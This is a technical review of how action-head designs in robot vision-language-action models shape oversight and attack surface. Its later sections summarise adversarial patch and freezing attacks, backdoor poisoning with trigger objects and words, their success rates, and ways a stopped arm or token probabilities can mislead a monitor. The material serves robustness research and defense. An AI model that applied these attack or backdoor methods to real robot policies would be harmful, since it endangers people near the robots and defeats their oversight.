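# How the choice of action representation shapes oversight and attack surface in robot policies

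## Four ways a robot policy can produce an action

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks, often with a person steering the robot remotely. The result is a policy, meaning a rule that maps the robot's observations to its next action.

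Inside a VLA, the pretrained vision-language network, or backbone, turns images and words into internal features, and the action head turns those features into movement. Nearly all language models end by assigning a probability to each possible next word, but action heads vary in how they produce their output. A token head picks discrete symbols that stand for ranges of motion values or pieces of a trajectory. A regression head computes the motion directly. Diffusion and flow-matching heads start with random noise and refine it in steps into a movement.

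Designers have mostly chosen among these heads for speed and accuracy, but the choice also affects safety. It changes how easily someone can monitor the policy, how well they can estimate its uncertainty, whether the policy can refuse a request, how easily an attacker can exploit the network's gradients, and where an engineer can insert a constraint before the arm moves.

### From camera image to motor command

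OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is a convenient example because much later work builds on it. As *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, a 224-by-224-pixel image passes through two vision encoders, which divide it into patches and compute a list of features for each patch. A small projector network maps those features into the input space of a language model, Llama 2, which processes them together with the words of the instruction. The language model's final features go to the output layer, which produces seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. A conventional controller converts these into joint motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

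OpenVLA's original design produces one such action per cycle. Most newer policies predict an action chunk, a block of several future actions, because planning ahead makes motion smoother and lets fewer small errors accumulate. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at a time (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). A policy need not carry out everything it predicts. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the number of steps predicted from the number executed before the policy looks again. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), a two-armed robot ran whole chunks of 25 actions at 25 actions per second, so it moved for a full second on one set of images. This helps an overseer because the plan for that second exists before the robot moves, but nothing the camera sees during that second can change the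 plan.

### Token heads: bins and compressed trajectories

A language model outputs discrete tokens, so the simplest way to make it produce continuous robot commands is to divide the range of each command dimension into bins and assign each bin a token. OpenVLA uses 256 bins per dimension, following RT-2, an earlier closed model from Google. RT-2 spread its bins between the smallest and largest values in the training data, while OpenVLA spreads them between the 1st and 99th percentiles so that a few outliers do not widen every bin.

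If a scale from -1 to 1 is divided into 256 equal bins, each bin is 2/256 wide, or about 0.0078. A command of 0.30 lies 1.30 above the bottom of the scale. Dividing 1.30 by the bin width gives 166.4, so the command falls in bin 166, counting from 0. The robot receives the middle of that bin, about 0.301. The rounding error is at most half a bin, or about 0.004.

To make room for the new symbols, OpenVLA's developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. Training then works exactly as it does for text. The head assigns a probability to every symbol, and the cross-entropy loss penalizes it for giving the correct one too little:

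$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{m} \log p(z_m \mid h, z_{<m})$$

Here $h$ stands for the backbone's features, $z_m$ for the correct symbol at position $m$, and $z_{<m}$ for the symbols before it. If the correct bin is 166 and the head gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 is on bin 167, which would be harmless, or on bin 20, which would send the arm the opposite way.

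At run time the head produces the seven symbols one at a time, each depending on those before it. Kim and colleagues measured 4.2 actions per second for OpenVLA on a data-center GPU, too slow for robots that need 25 to 50. For safety, it matters that decoded commands cannot leave the range the bins cover, which limits the size of each step, and that the action symbols share a vocabulary with ordinary words. Some other systems go further and write the intended action in plain language.

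Bins work badly for fast, dexterous movement, and *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed why. A two-armed shirt-folding robot with 14 command dimensions at 50 steps per second needs 700 symbols for one second of motion. Most are nearly identical to the symbol for the same joint a fiftieth of a second earlier, so a model can reach a low loss by copying. The team trained a small network to trace a smooth curve through four points and increased the sampling from 25 to 800 steps. The curve was no harder, but the error rose until the network just repeated its first value. On real shirt folding, policies trained with bins made no progress.

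The proposed remedy, FAST, compresses the trajectory before turning it into tokens. It rescales the commands, then applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which rewrites each dimension's path over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number, which reduces most of the fast waves to zero. It orders the resulting integers from the slowest wave to the fastest. Finally, byte-pair encoding merges common runs of integers into single tokens. This reduces one second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53.

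Suppose the command stays at 0.30 for 50 steps. Binning uses 50 symbols to encode it. Under the usual scaling, FAST's cosine transform represents it as a constant wave of size 2.12 and 49 other waves of size zero. FAST multiplies 2.12 by 10 and rounds the result to the integer 21, which decodes to 0.297.

Pertsch and colleagues combined FAST with the π0 backbone and matched the original π0's performance with a fifth of the GPU hours for training. The combined model took about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, compared with 100 for the original, because every token needs a pass through the full language model. FAST tokens are also harder to interpret than bin symbols, which each refer to one dimension at one moment. A FAST token can stand for a mixture of waves across several joints, so its probability does not translate into the probability that the gripper goes to a particular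 place.

*ActionPiece* (2026) reviews several tokenizers that learn the compression with a neural network. One of them, presented in *FASTer* (2025), also generates tokens in blocks to save time.

### Regression heads

A regression head drops the symbols. Kim and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that maps the final features straight to continuous commands. They also gave the language model a row of empty slots, one for each command in the chunk, and changed its attention pattern so that it fills all of them in a single pass. They named the recipe OpenVLA-OFT. Its training loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated commands, or L1 loss:

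$$L_{\text{L1}} = \frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \lvert \hat a_{k,d} - a_{k,d} \rvert$$

$K$ is the number of actions in the chunk and $D$ is the number of dimensions. If the demonstrated value is 0.30 and the head outputs 0.27, that command adds 0.03 to the sum. Unlike the token loss, this loss grows with the size of the error.

Inference involves no sampling and no loop. The same image and instruction give the same chunk every time, apart from small numerical effects in the hardware. With chunks of eight, the policy produced about 110 actions per second, 26 times as many as the original OpenVLA. The drawback is that the head outputs only a single number for each command, which doesn't show an observer how close it came to outputting a different one.

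### Diffusion heads

Diffusion models first became widely known for generating images. Chi and colleagues applied the method to robot actions. During training they take a demonstrated chunk $A$, add random noise $\varepsilon$ of a strength that depends on a step number $k$, and ask the network to work out which noise they added, given the observation $O$:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(O, A+\varepsilon, k) \rVert^2$$

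In the running example, the demonstrated command is 0.30 and the noise might be -0.50. The network receives their sum, -0.20, and should output the noise, -0.50. Subtracting the noise from the input recovers 0.30.

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit. Each denoising step is

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

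where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Chi and colleagues compare this to rolling downhill on a bumpy surface whose valleys are the good actions. Their policies trained with 100 noise levels, and a faster sampler let them act with 10 steps, in about a tenth of a second. Across 15 tasks they reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods.

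That first version was a fairly small network without a language-model backbone. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) put a diffusion head on a general-purpose policy trained on 800,000 robot episodes. Octo runs its backbone once per prediction and denoises only in the small head, so the extra steps add little computation.

### Flow-matching heads

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic. Black and colleagues used it for π0, which adds a 300-million-parameter "action expert" to a 3-billion-parameter backbone called PaliGemma. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\varepsilon$ to the demonstrated chunk $A$. Flow time $\tau$ runs from 0 at the noise end to 1 at the action end, and a point on the line is

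$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The velocity along this line is constant, $A-\varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the point, the flow time and the backbone's features $h$, and learns to predict the velocity:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, h) - (A-\varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

To act, the head draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps of size $\delta$, a procedure called Euler integration:

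$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, h)$$

π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. Say the noise is -0.90 and the right command is 0.30. The velocity is then 1.20, each step adds 0.12, the value passes -0.30 at the halfway point, and the tenth step arrives at 0.30.

The sign of the training target varies between papers. Black and colleagues print the target as $\varepsilon - A$, which would drive the action away from the demonstration under their own update rule. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives the consistent form used here. Other papers run flow time backwards, from 1 at the noise end to 0, so their sign is correctly reversed.

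π0.5, the successor to π0, also acts through a flow-matching expert. So does GR00T, NVIDIA's model family for humanoid robots, but with a more separate motor module. That module takes in the robot's joint state and an identifier for the type of robot, and consults the backbone's features as it generates the motion.

The original diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while flow matching uses randomness only at the start. With flow matching, an engineer who logs the initial noise along with the inputs can therefore replay the same chunk when trying to reproduce an incident.

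### Two ways round an obstacle

When there is one correct action, all four heads output values near 0.30. Their outputs differ when the demonstrations disagree. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the table at position 0, and half the human demonstrators steer to -0.4 and the other half to +0.4.

A token head with bins can represent this directly. It assigns a probability of about one half to each of bins 76 and 179 and very little to any other bin, so the arm clears the obstacle whichever of the two is sampled.

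Regression with a squared-error loss fails. The average loss for an output $a$ is $\tfrac12(a+0.4)^2 + \tfrac12(a-0.4)^2$, which equals $a^2 + 0.16$. This is smallest at $a = 0$, so the best possible regression head drives the robot straight into the obstacle.

With L1 loss, the distances from any output between -0.4 and +0.4 to the two demonstrated actions add up to 0.8, so the average loss is 0.4 everywhere in that range. The output may therefore settle anywhere between the two safe sides, including at the obstacle. But if 51% of demonstrators go right, the minimum moves to +0.4, because L1 loss is minimized at the median, whereas squared error is minimized at the mean. An L1 head therefore does well whenever the data have a clear majority, but an observer can't tell from its output whether they do.

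Diffusion and flow-matching heads sample one side per run. Under an ideal flow-matching field, the starting noise determines the side, with almost any positive value ending at +0.4 and almost any negative value at -0.4. The path is less direct than in the single-answer example because the network cannot yet determine at flow time 0 which side the noise belongs to, so the best velocity points at the average of the two, which is the obstacle. From a starting noise value of 0.90, ten ideal steps move the value to about 0.48 at the halfway mark, 0.35 at flow time 0.8, and then back up to 0.40. A head that took one large step instead of ten would land on 0. Intermediate steps are therefore informative, but an early one does not reliably predict the final action.

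Chi and colleagues observed something close to this in a simulated task where a robot can push a T-shaped block from the left or the right. Their diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. Two older methods favored one side, and a third learned both but failed to commit because it chose each action separately and could switch sides midway. A token head can fail in the same way if it predicts a whole chunk at once without conditioning later symbols on earlier ones.

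### One backbone, three heads

The best controlled evidence on how often real tasks resemble the obstacle example comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a single robot arm handles household objects. Its four common suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the items, Goal varies the aim, and Long (also called LIBERO-10) requires several actions in sequence. Scores are closed-loop success rates, the share of full task runs that the policy completes while it keeps reacting to what it sees.

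Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same OpenVLA backbone with different heads and ran 500 trials per suite. The original version, with binned actions and no chunking, averaged 76.5% success. Keeping the bins but producing chunks of eight actions in parallel raised that to 90.2%. Replacing the bins with an L1 regression head gave 95.3%, and replacing them with a diffusion head gave 95.4%. The comparison is unusually well controlled, except that the diffusion versions trained for up to 250,000 steps and the others for up to 150,000.

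Chunking and parallel decoding thus added almost 14 points, and the move from discrete to continuous actions added about 5. A study that compares the original OpenVLA with π0 and credits the gap to flow matching is mostly measuring other differences between the models. The 97.1% figure also reported for OpenVLA-OFT comes from a version that takes wrist-camera images and joint readings as extra inputs.

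Kim and colleagues attribute the near-tie between L1 and diffusion to the high capacity of the OpenVLA model. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because in the obstacle example the L1 loss is flat however large the network is. More likely, LIBERO's demonstrations seldom split evenly between different actions for the same image and instruction. If so, a high LIBERO score is little evidence of how a regression head behaves when demonstrations do split evenly.

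Results from other comparisons are mixed. Ghosh and colleagues found that Octo's diffusion head beat both squared-error and discretized heads. *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2024) reports that when Octo was fine-tuned on only 20 demonstrations, a plain linear head reached nearly twice the accuracy of the diffusion head. A larger regression network did almost as well as the linear head, so the diffusion head's extra parameters did not cause the gap.

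Rankings can also flip when conditions change. On standard LIBERO, Kim and colleagues list π0 at 94.2% and its FAST version at 85.5%. In *A1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the reverse order on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant that alters layouts, wording, textures and lighting, with π0 at 53.6% and the FAST version at 61.6%. The two models share a backbone design, but the figures come from separate evaluations, and how training each head changes the backbone may matter as much as the head itself.

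### What each head exposes

The four designs leave an outside observer with different material to work on, even before anyone examines the backbone's internal features.

| Head | What one query returns | How an observer could learn that two routes exist |
|---|---|---|
| Token, bins | A symbol, plus a probability for every alternative | Read the probabilities |
| Token, FAST | A symbol for part of a trajectory, plus probabilities | Decode several likely sequences and compare the motions |
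| Regression | One value per command | Not possible from the output alone |
| Diffusion | One sampled chunk and its denoising steps | Draw many samples |
| Flow matching | One sampled chunk, its steps and the predicted velocities | Draw many samples |

A token head provides probabilities without extra computation, but they need careful interpretation. When the head generates tokens one at a time, each probability depends on the tokens already chosen, so the record covers only the sequence generated, not the other sequences that were possible. A high probability means only that the motion resembles the training data for that situation, not that it is safe. Getting the same information from a sampling head takes extra computing time, although a head like π0's can store the backbone's result and rerun only the small action expert.

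The head also affects what an attacker can do. Neural networks are differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel would shift the output and adjust an image to push the output in a chosen direction. An attack that uses the model's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. A transfer attack is built on one model and used on another, usually because the attacker doesn't have access to the target's weights and gradients. OpenVLA and Octo have public weights, so anyone can build a white-box attack on them. If a private model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker can use the public model, which is closely related, to build a transfer attack.

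With a regression head, the gradient passes from the motor command back to the image in one pass. With a token head, the choice of a token has no useful gradient, but an attacker can target the probabilities computed just before it. With diffusion or flow matching, the gradient of the final action passes back through every denoising step and depends on the starting noise, though an attacker may also target a single step.

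### Mixed designs

Several recent policies combine these methods. The most influential combination uses tokens for training and flow matching for acting. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues argue that a newly added flow expert damages the backbone because its poor early gradients overwrite what the vision-language model had learned. In one of their examples, π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin but grasps a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone does not solve the problem, as their frozen version scored 0%.

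Their alternative trains the backbone to predict FAST tokens while training a flow expert on the continuous actions. The total loss is the token loss plus a weighted flow loss, but training blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone and prevents the FAST tokens and continuous actions from attending to each other. At run time, only the expert generates the robot's actions. π0.5 used an earlier, two-stage version that started with FAST tokens and added the expert later.

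In this arrangement, the backbone can still produce action tokens with probabilities, but these tokens do not drive the arm. They are a second prediction by a related part of the model, and nothing forces them to agree with the action the arm executes in an unfamiliar scene. A monitor that uses their probabilities to gauge confidence can therefore be misled.

Another mixture runs diffusion over the symbols themselves. *E0* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cuts each dimension into 2,048 bins, represents every bin as a vector with a single 1, and adds continuous noise to those vectors. At each of ten steps, the network assigns a probability to every bin, picks the most likely one, and mixes in less noise for the next step. A command of 0.30 falls in bin 1,331 and decodes to about 0.3003, so the finer grid removes most of the rounding error. The observer gets both kinds of evidence, a series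 of steps and a full set of probabilities at each step. DFM-VLA is similar but uses a discrete form of flow matching instead of diffusion.

### What released models use in 2026

Continuous heads now dominate, and flow matching is the most common way to build a generative one. Zhang and colleagues, writing in April 2026, describe action heads as "increasingly" diffusion- or flow-based, typically with 10 to 20 denoising steps. Their open model, A1, has two versions that share a backbone, one with an L1 head and one with a flow-matching head. At their best settings, the two reached 96.6% and 96.4% on LIBERO, a near-tie like the one found with OpenVLA a year earlier on a different backbone. Zhang and colleagues also report that flow-matching paths often reach the right kind of motion in fewer than three steps, and the remaining steps make it more precise. A1 therefore starts each round of denoising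 from the previous layer's output instead of from fresh noise.

The π series also has newer models, and the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites one called π0.7. Many published safety experiments still use OpenVLA, π0 and their direct descendants, whose weights outside researchers can obtain.

VLAct, released in August 2026, instead leaves the choice of action head to the user. *Beyond Data Scaling* presents it as a backbone that trains with three continuous heads at once (an L1 head, a π-style head and a GR00T-style head) and then discards them all. This design is based on experiments on simulated two-armed tasks. A π-style head attached to a vision-language model with no robot training reached 60.5% success. When the backbone was first trained on robot data with only an L1 head, the π-style head's success rate fell to 55.1%. Training the backbone with L1 and GR00T-style heads together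 raised the rate to 63.1%, even though the π-style head played no part in that training. The heads used in training affect the backbone, so two policies with nominally the same backbone may differ in the backbone itself.

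## The same attacks on three policies that output tokens

How a policy encodes movement as tokens may affect how easily an attacker can disrupt the robot. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on three policies that output tokens. OpenVLA failed under nearly all of them, and π0-FAST resisted them best. They attributed the difference to the tokenizers and considered simple binning the most fragile.

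OpenVLA uses equal bins, and π0-FAST uses FAST's compressed tokens. SpatialVLA uses adaptive grids whose cells follow the distribution of movements in the training data. It also adds 3D position information to the image features. Li and colleagues tested all three policies on the four LIBERO suites and also tested π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. Some of their attacks alter the camera image while the robot works. Others are backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that the policy misbehaves only when a trigger appears.

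### Gradients through a discrete choice

A token head computes a score $s_j$ for every bin, converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$ with softmax, and picks the most likely bin. A tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't change which bin is picked, so the executed command has no useful gradient. An attacker who has the weights differentiates the probabilities instead.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, did this in two ways. One reuses the cross-entropy loss from training but puts the attacker's preferred bin $t$ in place of the correct one, which gives $-\log p_t$. The other averages the bin values $c_j$, weighted by their probabilities:

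$$\bar a = \sum_j p_j c_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \bar a}{\partial s_j} = p_j\,(c_j - \bar a)$$

Suppose the correct command is 0.30 and the head gives a probability of 0.6 to bin 166 (0.30) and 0.4 to bin 20 (-0.84). The robot executes 0.30. The expected value is about -0.16, a command the head would never issue, but its gradient shows which pixel changes favor bin 20. As the attacker alters the image, the probabilities might shift to 0.49 and 0.51, and the expected value falls gradually to about -0.28. The executed command stays at 0.30 until bin 20 becomes more likely than bin 166, then jumps to -0.84. Because the output is discrete, the attacker's progress before the jump is visible in the probabilities but not in the arm's motion.

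### Three patch attacks and one that freezes the arm

Wang, Han and colleagues designed three attacks around an adversarial patch, a small colored square that the attacker places in the camera's view. Each has its own goal:

- The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) finds the end of each command's range that lies farthest from the correct value and pulls the expected value towards it. For a correct command of 0.30 on a scale from -1 to 1, that end is -1.
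- The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) works on the three commands that move the gripper through space. Its loss combines the cosine similarity between the attacked and correct directions with the reciprocal of the distance between them, so lowering the loss turns the gripper off course and widens the error.
- The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) uses cross-entropy to push chosen commands to a fixed value. In the main tests that value was zero, which suppresses movement along the chosen axes.

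The simulation patches were optimized on the OpenVLA version fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite, then reused on the versions for the other suites. UADA raised the average failure rate to 100%, from 23.5% with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. TMA caused failure in over 99% of runs when it suppressed any one of the three translation commands, but in only 67.6% when it suppressed rotation around the x-axis, probably because many of the tasks do not need that rotation.

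The fourth attack, *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), changes the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch. It aims to make a robot stop moving whatever instruction it receives. The attacker has the model's weights but does not know what the user will ask for, so the method alternates between two searches. One swaps words in sample instructions for synonyms to find the wordings that best resist freezing, and the other adjusts the image until even those wordings produce a "freeze" token. In OpenVLA this token stands for no movement, and in the other two models it ends the sequence. The stopped robot can appear to be on normal standby or to have finished its task, and an observer could also mistake its stillness for a refusal.

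### What the benchmark found

For UADA, UPA and TMA, Li and colleagues count every run in which the policy fails its task as a successful attack. For freezing attacks, they count only runs in which the arm stays still throughout. The table gives averages over the four suites. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard image attack, optimized here against a single instruction.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
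|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Task fails | 100% | 39.45% | Not applied |
| UPA | Task fails | 94.15% | 43.55% | Not applied |
| TMA | Task fails | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| PGD | Arm stays still | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
| FreezeVLA | Arm stays still | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |

Li and colleagues left two cells empty because UADA and UPA rely on bins. Neighbouring bin numbers, such as 166 and 167, represent neighbouring movements, so an average over bins is meaningful. FAST tokens have no such order, and a token doesn't keep its place in the sequence. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) shows that small noise in the movement can leave the division into tokens intact, while larger noise changes it, with many insertions and deletions.

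The FreezeVLA row is less certain than it looks. Its figures for every suite match those of Wang, Li and colleagues to the decimal, as do the PGD figures, so the two papers probably report the same measurements. Wang, Li and colleagues took them on single images, not full task runs. They also call the third model π0 and list its action head as continuous, but a continuous head does not emit the end-of-sequence token that the attack tries to trigger, so the model may have been π0-FAST.

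### Removing ordinary failures

Robots also fail without an attacker, and a rate defined as one minus task success includes those failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss backdoors. Results from other papers allow a rough correction. *FASTer* lists clean success rates of 78.1% for SpatialVLA and 85.5% for π0-FAST, which leaves ordinary failure rates of 21.9% and 14.5%. If an attack never rescues a run that would have failed anyway, the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins is

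$$\frac{F_{\text{attack}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}{1 - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

For TMA this gives 100% on OpenVLA, about 42% on SpatialVLA and about 12% on π0-FAST. The correction widens the gap between the models because ordinary failures made SpatialVLA and π0-FAST look less resistant than they are. Those failures therefore do not explain the ranking.

The correction is only as reliable as the clean rates, which come from separate evaluations. Li and colleagues' own SpatialVLA models may have been weaker than the ones evaluated there. After backdoor training, and with no trigger present, their models succeeded in only 14% to 23% of runs on the Long suite, so they failed about as often without an attack as the ordinary model did under UADA (82.8%). On the Object suite, however, the backdoored models failed 24% to 29% of clean runs, while the ordinary model failed only 16% under UADA. Backdoor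 training had evidently made the models less capable, so their clean failure rates overstate the ordinary model's.

### Is binning to blame?

The three models differ in much more than their tokenizers. π0-FAST's backbone, PaliGemma, is less than half the size of OpenVLA's, and SpatialVLA uses PaliGemma's successor at a similar size. The two models that resisted the attacks better have related backbones, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the backbone from that of the tokenizer. The three models also have different training data, and OpenVLA predicts one action per image, whereas the other two predict chunks of several actions.

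Li and colleagues class SpatialVLA's grids as a form of binning, yet UADA's rate falls by 60 points between OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, so binning alone can't explain the drop. The adaptive grid might explain it, but so might the backbone or the chunks. A proper test would require training one backbone with each tokenizer, keeping the data and chunk length fixed, and building a new attack for each version. Pertsch and colleagues showed that this kind of training is feasible when they trained OpenVLA on shirt folding with bins and with FAST, but they measured performance and did not attack the policies.

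It is also unclear whether π0-FAST is robust or the attacks were poorly suited to it. UADA and UPA need an ordered set of bins, but cross-entropy does not. An attacker can pick a movement, encode it with FAST and raise the probability of the resulting tokens. Bin order was not essential on OpenVLA either. Wang, Han and colleagues included a baseline that only pushes probability away from the correct bin. When both attacked the three translation commands in simulation, the baseline caused failure in 99.5% of runs and UADA in 100%. UADA's errors were larger, averaging 17.9% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 11.4% for the baseline.

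Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, supplied a stronger test of π0-FAST. Their attack, DURA, uses an image-generating diffusion model to search for patches that look like ordinary pictures. With access to the weights, it applies cross-entropy to the action tokens and optimizes one patch over many scenes and instructions. They use the same measure of success as Li and colleagues do for TMA, a failed task. On π0-FAST they found:

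| Condition | Average failure rate on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No patch | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 20.8% |
| TMA | 58.0% |
| DURA | 100% |

DURA reached 100% on every suite, so compressed tokens did not block a gradient-based attack. The TMA figure is more than 30 points above the 24.75% in AttackVLA, for nominally the same attack on the same model. Differences in implementation can evidently shift the result by about as much as the gap between SpatialVLA and π0-FAST that Li and colleagues attributed to tokenizers. Their 24.75% is also only about four points above the failure rate that Han and colleagues measured with a harmless patch, so their attack barely worked and is little guide to how the model would fare against an effective one.

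The freezing attacks showed a similar pattern. On the model that Wang, Li and colleagues call π0, PGD succeeded 2.5% of the time. Optimizing against 20 instructions instead of one raised the rate to 25.4%, and the full FreezeVLA method reached 59.8%. All three attacks were run on the same weights with the same limit on pixel changes. When they relaxed that limit for SpatialVLA, the average success rate rose from 73.3% to over 95%.

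DURA also has a version that uses no gradients. It submits images to the policy and uses the decoded movements to estimate how to change the patch. That version again caused 100% failure on π0-FAST but only 86.0% on OpenVLA, the reverse of AttackVLA's ranking. This comparison is also confounded, because Han and colleagues used a separate OpenVLA model for each suite and a single π0-FAST model for all four. Still, it is evidence against the idea that simple bins are inherently the weakest design. More likely, the earlier attacks were poorly suited to π0-FAST. Its tokenizer may make an attacker's work harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

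Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot carried out the attacker's chosen action, because a task can fail without the attacker controlling the arm. On OpenVLA, DURA with gradients raised this rate from 25.0% to 82.0% of time steps. They also tried to weaken the patches by compressing the image, reducing its color depth or adding noise. Tasks still failed at least 90% of the time on OpenVLA and at least 98% of the time on π0-FAST, so simple filters on the camera feed offer little protection.

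FAST may also introduce a weakness that bins lack. Any seven bin tokens decode to some command, but a FAST sequence must expand into exactly the right number of wave sizes. *ReAT* (2026) examined a FAST policy for stacking buckets, with no attacker involved. All 300 sequences encoded from human demonstrations decoded properly. When the policy generated its own sequences, always taking the most likely token, 251 of 300 had the wrong length and could not be decoded into a movement. That policy was probably unusually poor, given how well π0-FAST performs. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could disable a FAST policy just by scrambling its tokens. The arm's response would depend on how the control software handles an unreadable chunk.

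### Backdoors work on all three

The differences between the models mostly disappear when the attacker can tamper with training. Li and colleagues tested BadVLA, an attack that makes the policy fail its task when a trigger appears. With either a digital patch or a red mug as the trigger, the attack's average success rate was at least 98% on all three models. *BadVLA* (2025), which introduced the attack, had already reported rates above 93% on OpenVLA with a mug. TabVLA, which forces the gripper open, succeeded more than 92% of the time on every model when the instruction contained a trigger word, with or without a visual trigger. With the visual trigger alone, it succeeded 97.00% of the time on OpenVLA and 94.00% on π0-FAST, but 73.75% on SpatialVLA.

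This makes sense because training builds the backdoor's path from pixels to movement, so the attacker doesn't have to find one through a finished network. Training uses the same loss that teaches the policy its normal tasks, so any head that can learn from clean demonstrations can also learn from poisoned ones. The problem isn't limited to tokens, either. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) includes BadVLA and TabVLA among its baselines for SmolVLA, a small policy with a flow-matching head.

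BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues' own attack, has a more ambitious goal. When a particular object and a trigger word appear together, the policy should carry out a whole sequence of actions that the attacker chose, such as picking up the wrong item. The attack succeeded in 75.35% of runs on OpenVLA, 51.63% on SpatialVLA and 48.23% on π0-FAST, though another table in the paper gives 43.20% for π0-FAST at what appears to be the same setting. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between suites. π0-FAST was the most vulnerable of the three on the Long suite, at 44.0% compared with 19.2% for OpenVLA, but its rate on the Goal suite was only 10.0%, compared with 92.2% for OpenVLA.

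Part of the gap reflects skill, because a policy that cannot reliably finish its own tasks will also struggle to finish the attacker's. The backdoored SpatialVLA completed 61.00% of its normal tasks and OpenVLA 87.63%. As a rough adjustment, dividing the backdoor rate by the normal success rate gives nearly equal values for SpatialVLA (about 0.85) and OpenVLA (about 0.86). π0-FAST remains lower at about 0.64, largely because of the Goal suite.

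Defenses did poorly. Adding random noise to the camera image left BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA unchanged at about 75%, and screening the instructions with a language model lowered it to 54.67%. Placing protective text before each instruction cut the rate to zero but stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

### On real arms

The gap between the models was smaller in physical tests, although the experiments differ too much to compare directly. Wang, Han and colleagues put a UADA patch in front of a UR10e arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, and reported that the attack succeeded in just over 43%. Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch and placed it in view of a Franka arm running π0-FAST. The failure rate was 42.5%, compared with 24.75% in simulation.

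It is hard to tell how much of that 42.5% the patch caused. The closest comparison in the paper is a policy with the BackdoorVLA backdoor, which succeeded in 60% of runs on the same type of arm when no trigger was present. If the unmodified policy also failed about 40% of the time, the patch added very little. The backdoor results are easier to interpret because the attack succeeds only if the arm performs a specific behavior. BackdoorVLA made the arm carry out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials. TabVLA succeeded in only 20%, compared with more than 90% in simulation.

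Han and colleagues used a more direct check when they tested DURA on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. With the printed patch in view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen action and then stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

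## Attacks on the denoising steps of flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies such as π0 have a reputation for coping with disturbances better than policies that output tokens. The main evidence comes from *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025), which tested three policies on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance. Six corrupt the camera image, for example with noise, dead pixels or blur. Five alter the commands sent to the arm, three reword the instruction, and three change the surroundings by pushing the arm, adding objects or varying the light. None of them targets a particular model, including the "adversarial prompts", which contain typos and distracting remarks. Averaged over all 17, π0 completed 62.6% of its runs, 27.9 percentage points more than OpenVLA and 5.1 more than π0-FAST.

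The 5.1-point gap between π0 and π0-FAST is the better guide to the effect of the action head. The two share a backbone design, so the head probably accounts for more of the difference between them, and Guo and colleagues credit the gap to π0's head. OpenVLA also differs from π0 in its backbone, training data and chunk length, and it uses one fixed camera, while π0 adds a wrist camera. That camera alone can matter a great deal. When *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the angle of the fixed camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one.

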